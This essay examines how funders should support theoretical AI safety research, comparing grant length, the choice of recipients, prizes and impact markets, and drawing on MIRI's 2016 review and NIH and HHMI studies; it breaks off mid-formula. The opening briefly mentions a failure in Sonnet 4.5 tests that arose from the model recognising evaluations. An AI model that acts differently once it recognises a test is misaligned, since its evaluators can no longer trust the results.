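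New models create new problems as well as new methods. Nobody could have planned several years ahead to fix the particular failure in the Sonnet 4.5 tests, because it appeared when a new model became better at recognising the tests. A funder that decides every few months can fund work on such a problem soon after it appears.

But a grant without deliverables would have let the sparse autoencoder researcher change subject as soon as the evidence turned against the work. Promised outputs tie researchers to an old plan, and a one-year project with fixed milestones can do that too. The speed of AI progress is therefore a reason to avoid detailed long-term plans, but a much weaker reason to avoid long-term support for a person.

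Researchers who are free to change course won't necessarily do so. They build up skills and reputations in one method, and the DeepMind team thinks the usual mistake is persisting too long.

Long commitments also reduce the funder's freedom to redirect money. With a steady budget and evenly spaced grants, a funder that makes only five-year awards can redirect about a fifth of its money each year, compared with a third for three-year awards and all of it for one-year awards. That limit matters less while budgets are growing. If Coefficient had promised in 2025 to repeat all of that year's $351 million in AI safety grants in 2026, it would still have had about $650 million for new ideas.

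Theoretical results may stay relevant for longer than experimental ones. FairBot's behaviour doesn't depend on how companies build language models, so a new kind of model wouldn't invalidate the proof. The DeepMind researchers agree that foundational work is more attractive to people who expect future AI to be very different from today's. They also warn that it is hard to predict which findings will apply to future systems, and suggest choosing topics that have stayed relevant for years across several kinds of network. If truly dangerous systems arrive soon, they expect the first ones to resemble current language models, which makes studying the newest models a fairly safe choice.

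### Keeping researchers accountable

A funder that never checks on its researchers may get very little for its money. Ricón, who is sympathetic to long grants, warned on Nintil that unconditional support could become "an unproductive sink of resources". He compared deciding when to stop funding someone to the halting problem in computer science: no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. A funder has similar trouble telling whether a scientist with no results is a month from a breakthrough or will never have one. Most funders settle for a fixed period followed by a review.

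Economists have modeled how such reviews might work. In one model that Carnehl and colleagues describe, a project has an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, and the best arrangement sets a soft deadline for that step and a hard deadline for the finished project. In another, the funder can pay for inspections that reveal whether the researcher has been working, and the best schedule spaces them at regular intervals. A theory grant could use both ideas, with a flexible deadline for a first account of the problem and a yearly discussion with someone who can follow the reasoning.

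These models assume that researchers would rather be doing something else. Many scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own questions, which suggests that they want to do the work. Carnehl and colleagues cite an argument that such freedom is efficient in the early stages of research, even if some scientists pursue other directions. Manso's model also supports such freedom for people who would work hard anyway.

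Giving researchers freedom might still not produce the boldest research. An earlier draft by Carnehl and colleagues discusses a model in which questions close to existing knowledge are easier to answer, and researchers don't fully account for how much a distant discovery would help others. In the model, grants that lower the cost of research lead them to somewhat more novel questions, but not to "moonshots", meaning extremely novel questions whose answers would guide later work. To get moonshots, a funder may need to offer a prize or a grant for a named goal. Prizes work best where everyone can recognise success, and alignment has few goals as clear as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which a German foundation offered a prize in 1908.

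In the online debate about young researchers, the participant who objected that past grants had achieved little called the choice a "bandit problem", after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about each only by playing it. Money spent on a poor machine could have gone into a better one, so the gambler has to balance trying machines to learn their payouts (exploration) against playing the one that seems best so far (exploitation).

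One participant argued that early-career funding had yet to produce field-changing research. They mainly meant grants for learning new skills or changing career, many of them from the Long-Term Future Fund, and grants to people leaving MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They also thought that more opportunists were applying now that word had spread. They proposed setting a higher bar for applicants and spending some of the money on other approaches. The participant had no statistics and had benefited from such support. They called the lack of results only a small piece of evidence, because everyone knew that success was unlikely.

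A funder might learn little from a run of early-career grants that produce no field-changing work. Suppose it thinks the success rate is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 500. After 50 grants with no success, the probability that the higher rate is right falls from 50% to 40%, which is not enough to justify giving up on early-career grants. If the two possible rates were one in 20 and one in 100, the same 50 failures would cut the probability of the higher rate to 11%.

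Both calculations assume that the grants gave people a fair chance. The participant who had proposed two-year grants with mentoring disputed that. If field-changing work takes at least three years, one-year grants with no follow-up would produce none of it under either assumption, and their failure would not be evidence about longer support.

The first participant called the proposal a great programme but a different kind of intervention. The two still disagreed about the bar. The first worried that newcomers who looked for wholly new ideas would waste a lot of effort, and wanted them to understand earlier theoretical work before moving on from it. The other agreed that the bar should be high but wanted it to be "differently shaped", based on the mentors' judgement.

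Longer grants would be cheap to try by the field's current standards. Fifty two-year grants of $100,000 a year each would cost $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. But if only one grant in 100 leads to field-changing work, a trial of that size would more likely than not produce no such work.

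## The case that who chooses matters more than how long the grant lasts

A third view is that results depend mostly on who gets the grants, who chooses the recipients and how varied the grants are as a group. Which 50 newcomers get funded may matter more than whether they get one year of money or two.

Suppose one in every 100 one-year grants leads to field-changing work. A funder that learned to choose twice as well would double its expected successes for little more than the cost of extra reviewing. If it switched to three-year grants instead, it could support only a third as many people, so each person's chance of success would have to triple just to produce the same number of successes. But if the work can't succeed in under three years, one-year grants will fail however well the funder chooses.

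The argument also assumes that somebody can choose well. In theoretical alignment research, that is hard to establish.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had moved to full-time technical AI safety research in 2013. MIRI submitted five recent results it thought particularly noteworthy, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do.

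Four of them dealt with logical uncertainty. If a digit of π is too far out for anyone to calculate, it seems sensible to give a one-in-ten chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory allows only zero or one, because mathematics already fixes the answer. MIRI wanted a theory of reasonable guesses in such cases. The other paper was about software that checks proofs about new versions of itself.

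Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers of MIRI's research. They judged the arguments, their novelty, how hard the results were to get, and whether the results improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, judged how far the results advanced MIRI's programme and whether more work like this would reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

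The reviewers disagreed widely about how hard the work was. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two outside opinions of a paper on making predictions when the answers arrive after ever longer delays. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and pointed out gaps in MIRI's proof. MIRI later published clarifications. The outside reviewer of the paper on self-checking software estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately.

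The advisers disagreed less about relevance. Of the two who reviewed the self-checking paper, one rated it about as promising as other safety research and the other rated it less promising than usual, but both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it studied. The advisers as a group thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) produced transformative AI within 20 years, a forecast that nobody could test by checking the proofs.

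MIRI's executive director answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). Soares accepted many of the criticisms but judged some of the work by a different standard. Both outside reviewers of the paper "Inductive Coherence" complained that its method would be far too slow to use. Soares replied that the existing ideal methods could not be computed at all, so a method that a computer could finish in principle was progress.

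Soares also thought that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delayed answers was compelling by itself. One showed how to respect the logical relations between mathematical claims and the other how to learn from patterns in them, but the simplest methods for the two tasks conflicted. Trying to combine them led MIRI to "logical induction", a more general theory that does both. MIRI submitted this as its fifth result, but hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so the outside reviewers never saw it. They judged the two papers separately, without knowing about the theory that came from combining them.

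### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It compared MIRI's total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Staff thought they could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. The grant was the largest MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016).

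Staff said they supported making a grant at all because they were unsure of their own assessment, valued MIRI's unusual outlook, and credited it with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values. They also meant part of the money to recognise the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

A year later, Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million over three years as general support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons for the change. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research.

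MIRI went from one guaranteed year of funding to three partly because a different person had read its work. This is good evidence that who judges a grant can determine how long it lasts. It doesn't show that either judgement was right, because that depends on MIRI's later research.

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, a lukewarm review was only weak evidence against its work. Suppose 80% of reviewers would be lukewarm about valuable theory, and 95% about worthless theory. A funder who began 50% confident that the theory was valuable would still be 46% confident after one lukewarm review, but 80% confident after one enthusiastic review.

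But a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one. With the same numbers, and if reviewers judge independently, 20 reviews of worthless theory would have a 64% chance of including at least one that was enthusiastic. So learning only that someone among the 20 was enthusiastic should raise the funder's estimate from 50% to just 61%. Open Philanthropy had some protection against this mistake, because it gave weight to the reviewer's standing and said it had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited.

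In comments that Soares published, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected the most useful safety techniques to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. If he's right, a funder who judges a result by how easily someone else could get it penalises some of the best work. Worthless results can be simple too, so a funder can't treat simplicity as a good sign either.

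The best-informed judges may also be the least independent. Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his deeper understanding might explain his optimism, but he had also worked with MIRI's researchers. The pool of judges was small, too. Amodei also helped Open Philanthropy review applications to a separate call for proposals by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

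All this effort went into judging an organisation that already had papers to show. A theorist in the first year of a project might have only notes, and no funder could afford a dozen reviewers for a $50,000 grant. Open Philanthropy thought most of its open questions about MIRI were "best assessed on a longer time frame", and planned a deeper reassessment after two years. So longer support can help with selection by giving the funder time to find out whether its first judgement was wrong.

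### Funding open-ended research as a hedge

A funder might have good reason to support some theories even if it can't tell which is best. In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Kidd expected some of its open-ended research to have a low chance of succeeding, but thought it might be critical if mainstream methods failed, if AI suddenly became much more capable, or if the world had more time than he expected.

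Kidd thought MATS had the better overall mix of research. The case for PIBBSS was that MATS and the AI companies already covered the mainstream, while large funders were moving towards applied work. So whether a project was a good choice could depend on what everybody else was funding.

Suppose a field has 95 mainstream grants and five open-ended ones, with an 80% chance that the world will need the mainstream methods and a 10% chance that it will need the open-ended research. If each doubling of the grants for an approach adds one unit of value when the world needs that approach, the next open-ended grant is worth about 2.4 times as much as the next mainstream one (0.1/5 against 0.8/95). The advantage disappears at about 12 open-ended grants. Hedging can therefore justify funding a modest amount of theory even when most theory will never matter, but it doesn't help a funder choose between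 theorists.

Kidd admitted not knowing how to evaluate such research and preferred to defer to experts, and PIBBSS seemed well placed to provide them. But Kidd hadn't examined how PIBBSS selected its applicants and wasn't fully confident in it. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, explained that one programme was designed for lower variance and reflected the research tastes of the staff who supported it. The summer fellowship used a selection committee and left final decisions to mentors to get a wider range of work.

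Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, wasn't entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because they had no feedback to guide them. She still wanted ambitious theory, but she wanted it to start making testable predictions about real systems. A commenter doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira thought that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from the industrial advances around them, and that PIBBSS's criteria wouldn't have excluded such people.

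Length matters in Kidd's argument too. Kidd wanted more "connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments, and thought they ideally needed a programme of 12 to 24 months. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, so better selection alone would not have made it long enough.

### Prizes and payment after the fact

Funders can also avoid predicting who will succeed by paying for good work once it exists. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (2026) recommends prizes when people know the goal but not how to reach it or who is best placed to try. Applicants may know things about their own chances that they can't credibly show a funder, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge. MIRI told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions, and the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, later ran a prize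 contest.

The obvious weakness of prizes is that they favour people with savings or a salary, because researchers need something to live on until they win. Suppose a project takes two years, living costs are $100,000 a year, and the researcher has a 10% chance of winning. The prize would have to be $2 million to cover those costs on average, and nine out of ten researchers in that position would still get nothing.

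Even a guaranteed payment can come too late. According to UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute replaced payment on completion with monthly payments in arrears to ease researchers' cash-flow problems. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes another fund that offers both advance grants of $5,000 to $35,000 and prizes for finished work. That fund has more than $200,000 for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

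Impact certificates are a more elaborate solution. Investors pay for a project at the start in return for shares in it, and if a funder later rewards the project, the shareholders get the money. The researcher has an income, and investors who spot good work early can make a profit.

The blogger Scott Alexander and the team behind Manifund tried an impact market with 18 small forecasting projects. In *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (2023), Alexander reports that investors spent $33,220 on work that five judges valued at $21,125 about six months later. Only one project made its investors a profit. Alexander and a colleague then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total offered to $31,125.

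The judges disagreed most about an unfinished project to build a similar market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the organisers paid the median valuation of $1,000. Paying the median protects a funder from one judge's bad idea, but it also rules out large payments based on one person's enthusiasm, which was part of the reason MIRI got its funding in 2017. Giving each judge a separate budget, as Manifund does with its regrantors, avoids this problem.

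Alexander had hoped that certificates would free funders from predicting the future, but the judges still had to guess what one unfinished project would become. He offered the project's backers a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded. Slow theoretical work would often pose the same problem for judges.

Later trials attracted few investors. Manifund (2024) reviewed three programmes. In one, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects that had missed out on ordinary grants, while the same grant round gave $1.35 million directly to 33 others. Manifund found no case in which certificates had led to better funding decisions. In another programme, the best projects received no money from investors at the start, which suggested that a simple prize would have worked just as well. By 2026, in *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund accepted that its small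 trials hadn't worked out, though it still believed in the idea on a larger scale.

These trials were small and mostly outside AI safety, so they are weak evidence about how a large market with committed buyers would work. But investors in any such market would still have to judge projects in advance, and if they can't tell good theory from bad, they will have the same problem the funder had.

Manifund argues that some people choose unusually well. In 2023, its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, which began as a planned six-month project on how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged into Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant and calculates that an investor in 2023 would have made 53 times their money.

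This is an impressive record of spotting something that a larger funder would later want. But the 53-fold return measures later funding rather than any improvement in AI safety, and it comes from a grant that Manifund singled out as possibly the best of its year. To show that its regrantors choose well, Manifund would need to compare all their grants with those of other funders.

### Where the three positions part

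The sharpest disagreement is whether freedom changes what researchers do. Supporters of long grants expect the same person to attempt a harder problem once the money is secure. If selection matters most, bold researchers will pursue their ideas under almost any terms, as Capecchi did, and cautious ones will stay cautious even on a five-year grant. Some evidence from other sciences suggests that grant design works mainly by changing who is selected. The best test would follow the same researchers, or very similar ones, under different grant terms.

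The records of existing programmes are harder to interpret, because a long-funded institute with important results may have chosen exceptional people, and a short programme with many papers may have chosen problems that were easy to finish. Supporters of long grants could point to valuable theory that most reviewers had expected to fail, since those reviewers would have missed it even if they had selected more carefully. Supporters of short grants need to show that early reviews identify the projects worth continuing.

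Funding terms also affect who stays in the field. Someone with a family or a well-paid offer from an AI company may leave after a one-year grant even if their research is going well. Short grants undo some of the benefit of choosing carefully if the people who leave are as good as those who stay, but the turnover helps the funder if mostly weaker researchers leave.

The remaining dispute is about how soon AI will be able to do most human work. If that happens within three years, a five-year project is worth much less, unless its partial results are useful before then. Kidd's hedge gives even people who expect AI to advance quickly a reason to fund some slow research, but how much depends on how likely they think slower progress is.

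## What other sciences show about long and flexible funding

Biomedical funders in the United States have offered long, flexible grants alongside ordinary ones for decades, and the scientists who get the long grants usually have better records. Economists still disagree about why. Some of the gap may be a treatment effect, where the grant changes the people who receive it. Some is a selection effect, which comes from differences in who applies and whom the funder picks. Only a treatment effect would give an AI safety funder a reason to lengthen grants for the people it already supports.

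### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won one of five prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were worth about a third of a typical NIH grant, so the winners still depended on NIH money.

An HHMI appointment was in effect a long, flexible grant. Most lasted five years, and investigators could drop a failing project at any time. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. How much an investigator had published made no detectable difference to the first renewal but a clear difference to the second, so HHMI tolerated early failure and rewarded later success, as Manso's model implies funders should. Investigators who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years. The standard NIH grant, the R01, typically ran for three to five years,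 paid for a specific project and stopped if the renewal failed.

A direct comparison would overstate the effect of HHMI funding, because HHMI investigators had achieved more before they were appointed. They already had an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1% for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching the groups.

They first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from information such as sex, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. They dropped four investigators because no prize winner had a comparable record, and 45 prize winners because they had almost no chance of appointment. In the main analysis, they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance counted nine times as much as one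 with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared the change in each group's output after the appointments. If the investigators went from two top papers to five while the weighted prize winners went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers.

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also had 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Azoulay and colleagues took the additional flops as a sign of risk-taking, since selecting more talented people would not be expected to produce more failures.

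The flops are weaker evidence of exploration than they look, because the investigators published more papers of every kind. In the comparisons that weight the groups but ignore changes over time, investigators published about 25% more papers and 31% to 37% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped was only 4% to 9% higher. After appointment, the investigators' topics also overlapped less with their earlier ones than the prize winners' topics did, which is better evidence of exploration.

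For about three years after the appointments, the two groups produced papers at similar rates. The HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged a similar scheme at the end of a three-year grant might have seen no benefit, and the longest AI safety grants described earlier last three years.

### How well the matching worked

Ricón argued on Nintil that the two groups were too different for weighting to make them comparable. HHMI's judges studied each shortlisted scientist's work and plans in depth, but the statistical model used only a few counts and categories. By one standard measure, the model explained about 16% of the variation in who was appointed.

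A low figure is a problem if the unexplained part reflects the judges' sense of who was about to do great work, and Ricón thinks much of it probably does. If HHMI had instead chosen among similar candidates by lottery, the model would have explained very little, but the comparison would have been excellent.

He compares the problem to picking fund managers by their past returns. Suppose two scientists each produced four top papers in the last five years, but one usually averages four while the other averages two and was lucky. Over the next five years, they produce four and two. If the judges had spotted the first scientist and given her an award that had no effect, comparing the two scientists before and after the award would still make it appear to have added two top papers, a rise of 100%. The prize winners did produce fewer top papers after the appointment date, which fits this explanation.

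Azoulay and colleagues also published estimates by other methods, and these vary a great deal. The percentages below follow from their published coefficients.

| Extra output of HHMI investigators | Without matching | Before and after, unmatched | Before and after, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 162% | 43% | 96% |

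Ricón trusts the 43% estimate more than the matched method's 96%, because he thinks that method is more easily biased by trends that began before the appointments. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the matched method, which they chose to deal with such trends. The sample is too small to settle which estimate is better. The rough 95% intervals are 23% to 215% for the higher estimate and 8% to 92% for the lower.

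Azoulay and colleagues responded to some of these worries. Before the appointments, the two groups worked on similarly new topics and were cited by a similarly wide range of journals. The same kind of senior scientists had judged both groups. Universities could also nominate very few people, so adventurous scientists could not simply put themselves forward. Ricón replied that a university that knows HHMI's tastes will nominate adventurous people anyway, and that scientists now apply to HHMI themselves.

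Even if the whole effect were real, it would be the combined effect of several features of HHMI funding. HHMI investigators had more money as well as more time, met every year to discuss their work, and defended it before a panel of eminent scientists at each renewal. Azoulay and colleagues found that the investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. An AI safety funder could copy only the five-year term, but nobody knows how much of the effect the term produced.

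HHMI also chose people who already ran successful laboratories. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is an established researcher with a large grant to build a team, such as Geoffrey Irving at Resolution. The study is much less informative about a newcomer with an untested idea, and Azoulay and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to less exceptional scientists.

### The NIH Pioneer awards

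In 2004 the NIH started its own scheme for funding people, the Director's Pioneer Award. Applicants wrote a five-page essay without a budget, and they didn't need preliminary data. Winners received $500,000 a year for five years and had to spend most of their research effort on a substantially new line of work.

*Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program-DP1* (Anderson, 2013) reports an outside evaluation of the first 35 awards, which cost $87.5 million. The evaluators compared the Pioneers with similar scientists on R01 grants, with HHMI investigators, with unsuccessful finalists, and with 30 random sets of R01 grants that each cost about as much as all the Pioneer awards together.

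Ninety-four experts rated up to five of each scientist's best papers, with funding acknowledgements hidden. They rated the Pioneers' work well above that of the similar R01 holders for both impact and innovation. But the Pioneers had about twice as much money and published more papers per grant. Someone who chooses their best five papers from 40 will usually have a stronger set than someone who chooses from 20, even if their work is equally good on average.

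Pioneer awards compared less favourably with ordinary grants at equal cost. The money for 35 Pioneer awards would have paid for between 64 and 100 ordinary grants, and most of the random sets of ordinary grants received more citations in total, according to Nintil. Pioneers did have more of the very highly cited papers than similar R01 holders, so the award may have produced a few exceptional results in place of a larger amount of ordinary work. A funder of alignment theory might welcome that trade. Total citations are a poor guide for such a funder, because hundreds of minor papers can have more citations than one result that changes the field. The evaluation doesn't report exceptional papers per dollar, so it can't show whether the trade was a good one.

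Ricón reports that 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their proposed research at least in part, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% pursued all of it. Some of the work the award funded would therefore probably have gone ahead without it. A rejected theoretical project in AI safety may be less likely to go ahead, because Coefficient dominates the field's funding and theorists probably have fewer other funders to apply to.

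The winners used their freedom. Evaluators interviewed 21 Pioneers for an earlier report and found that seven had changed what they planned to study and six thought their project had failed. A scheme meant to encourage risk should produce some failures, but there is no similar count for ordinary grants to compare with.

The Pioneers' results also suggest that five years of funding may capture most of the benefit of a longer commitment. HHMI funded its investigators for about 15 years on average, while Pioneer awards lasted five. Experts still rated the two groups' work about equally, and papers and citations per dollar were similar. But the groups differed in age, field and funding, so this is only a hint.

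### A survey experiment on grant length

HHMI and the NIH changed grant length, money and freedom at once. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated length from money by asking professors about imaginary grants with randomly set sizes and lengths. They emailed 131,672 researchers at about 150 American institutions, and 4,175 professors who did research completed the survey.

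Each professor imagined receiving between $100,000 and $2 million to spend on any research over two to ten years. They then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of current projects, or greater accuracy. Because Myers and Tham assigned the terms at random, differences between the answers can't come from ambitious scientists seeking out longer grants.

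Doubling a grant's length cut the share of professors who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. On average, length had no clear effect on the share who chose riskier projects, which was 53% overall.

The average covers two groups that responded differently. Longer grants made professors with tenure, meaning a permanent post, more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without it. When a grant lasts five years instead of three, the two groups' responses differ by about five percentage points. Myers and Tham suggest that a professor without tenure may face a performance review long before a longer grant would make any difference.

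This result for untenured professors weakens the case for giving long grants to young alignment theorists, few of whom have permanent jobs. But it may not apply to them. An untenured professor's insecurity comes mainly from the university's tenure decision, which a grant can't change. An independent AI safety researcher often has no job apart from the grant, so five guaranteed years could provide some of the security that tenure gives a professor.

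Myers and Tham conclude that grant design has small effects on what researchers do. Changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's length or size, which they consider realistic, moved the share of researchers choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They expect design to matter more by influencing which researchers a grant attracts.

AI safety funders are considering much larger changes, such as replacing a one-year grant with a three-year one. Myers and Tham never offered a grant shorter than two years, so their results don't cover that change. If the pattern held outside the range they tested, tripling a grant's length would open a sizable gap, about 11 points, between tenured and untenured professors.

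In a second experiment, professors imagined a shorter grant of a stated size and said how much money would make a longer one equally attractive. On average, they would accept $607,000 over eight years in place of $782,000 over three and a half. Myers and Tham estimate that the average researcher would give up about $50,000, or roughly 4% to 7% of the grant, for one more year. They model a grant's value to a researcher as proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D is the duration and γ is about 0.8. A 1% increase in money is then worth nearly as much as a 4% increase in time.

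The extra year in this experiment only gave the professor longer to spend the same sum, and any money left at the end was lost. When AI safety researchers ask for three years instead of one, they usually mean three years' pay. The $50,000 figure is weak evidence of how much they would value that, especially since grants and similar temporary money covered only about 16% of the average professor's salary in the survey. Someone who pays rent out of a $100,000 grant gains little from permission to spread it over three years.

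The survey results also call for caution because only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed it. They found little sign of bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents and randomly varied the reminders and rewards. The more serious limitation is that respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Scientists who actually received a seven-year grant might be more or less willing to take risks or enter new fields than they predicted.

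Myers and Tham also found that larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start in new directions, although the second effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. For early theoretical work, which needs little equipment, a modest grant over several years could suit exploration better than a large one of the same length. Few such grants exist to test the idea. Of the 222,041 American university grants that Myers and Tham examined, fewer than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million.

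### Permanent laboratories and easier renewal

Senior scientists in the NIH's own laboratories have funding that is closer to permanent. They don't apply for grants, and outside scientists review their past work about every four years. Researchers can compare the two systems using output data for 1,594 in-house projects and 97,054 external grants, all funded between 2009 and 2019.

After adjustments for topic, collaboration and the scientists' earlier records, external grants produced more papers and citations per dollar. In-house projects produced more, per dollar, of the research that clinical studies later cited, a measure closer to the NIH's purpose of improving health. The pattern held when each in-house project was compared with the one or four most similar external grants.

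Universities subsidise external research, partly by paying for student labour, so it looks cheaper than it is. The NIH can hire people whose interests already fit its mission, so the clinical citations may reflect whom it hires. The data also leave out projects with a record of renewal, including many of the longest-running external lines of work.

University scientists need papers and citations to win their next grant, and they produced those cheaply. If the pattern is real, a safety institute with secure funding could look inefficient by those measures while doing more of the work its funder wanted. To find out whether it was, the funder would have to decide what counts as useful safety research and measure that.

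Secure funding can also come from a generous renewal rule. The NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) offers the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which supports a scientist's whole research programme for five years. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* explains that NIGMS promised to keep funding most holders at renewal, though it can raise or lower their budgets.

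When the first MIRA awards came up for renewal in 2021, the institute renewed 86% of them, compared with 45.3% of its R01s, according to FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. Among scientists who had entered early in their careers, the rates were 72% and 33%. FASEB later reported that the gap had lasted, with renewal rates of at least 78% for MIRA and at most 44% for R01s in each of three years.

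If the 2021 rates applied at every review, 74% of MIRA holders would keep their award through two renewals, compared with 21% of R01 holders. This difference isn't evidence about the quality of the research, because the institute had largely decided in advance to keep renewing MIRA awards. R01 holders also often have several grants, so losing one may not end their work.

Selection also affects the figures. The first established scientists eligible for a MIRA already had two NIGMS R01s or one worth more than $400,000, according to the institute's *MIRA Status and Future Plans* (2016). According to NIGMS (2022), established applicants still needed at least one comparable grant. Scientists who tried to convert an R01 into a MIRA succeeded 52% of the time, only slightly more often than those who tried to renew one, but staying in the scheme was far easier.

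Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, reported that established MIRA holders published more papers a year than similar R01 holders. The earliest groups of new scientists with MIRAs also published more than similar R01 holders, while later groups showed no difference but had had less time to publish. MIRA holders also applied for fewer other NIH grants, so they probably spent less time on applications. However, the number of papers does not show how bold the research was, and scientists who chose a flexible award may have differed from those who kept their R01s in ways the matching did not account for.

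### Newer evidence on risk

MIRA's renewal rule may matter more than its five-year term. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined which NIH grants won renewal. It measured risk by whether the work had extreme results, disrupted earlier research, departed from the scientist's previous work, or stood out from what others in the field were doing. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, even after adjustment for differences between scientists, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

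A longer grant with an ordinary renewal review would only postpone this penalty. A scientist who knows that reviewers will mark down a risky project in year five has a reason to avoid it in year one. As in the earlier worked example, forgiveness seems to matter more than length. However, the result is observational, and the reviewers may have seen real weaknesses, not recorded in the data, in some of the risky projects.

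*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises two other studies that reach different conclusions about who benefits. In one, Veugelers and colleagues looked at the European Research Council, which makes large grants of up to five years. Scientists with a history of risky research were less likely to win a grant. Early-career winners went on to do more risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but senior winners did not.

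This seems to contradict Myers and Tham, who found that longer grants encouraged only tenured professors to take risks. But they asked researchers to imagine receiving grants of different lengths, while the European comparison was between scientists who won a large grant and those who didn't. A large grant may free a young scientist from a senior colleague's agenda even if an extra year on the same grant would change little. The European winners had also impressed a panel, so selection may explain some of the difference.

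The second study, by Wang and colleagues, compared competitive project grants in Japan with block funding, which institutions receive and distribute internally. Research funded by competitive grants was more novel on average, but this held only for high-status scientists. Low-status scientists did less novel research with competitive grants than with block funding. If AI safety resembles Japanese science in this respect, steady institutional support would suit unknown theorists better than competitive project grants, while established researchers could do well under competition.

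None of these studies randomised the length of real grants. Myers and Tham considered useful natural experiments "virtually non-existent", because funders have tried so few combinations of grant size and length. They thought a field experiment would be too expensive, because the median grant in their population was $300,000 over three years.

### What a trial in AI safety would need

An AI safety funder could run such an experiment with money it already planned to spend on research. It would choose applicants good enough to support, then randomly assign each one a patient grant or a short-cycle grant. Any later difference between the two groups that was too large to be chance would be an effect of the type of grant.

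Public funders have begun to do similar things. The UK set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to run experiments on how it funds science, and the unit has produced evidence on awarding grants partly by lottery, according to IFP, an American think tank. Randomising the length of a grant is no harder to administer than randomising who gets one.

The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose 10% of researchers on short grants produce an influential result, and the funder wants to know whether patient grants raise that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is

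n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

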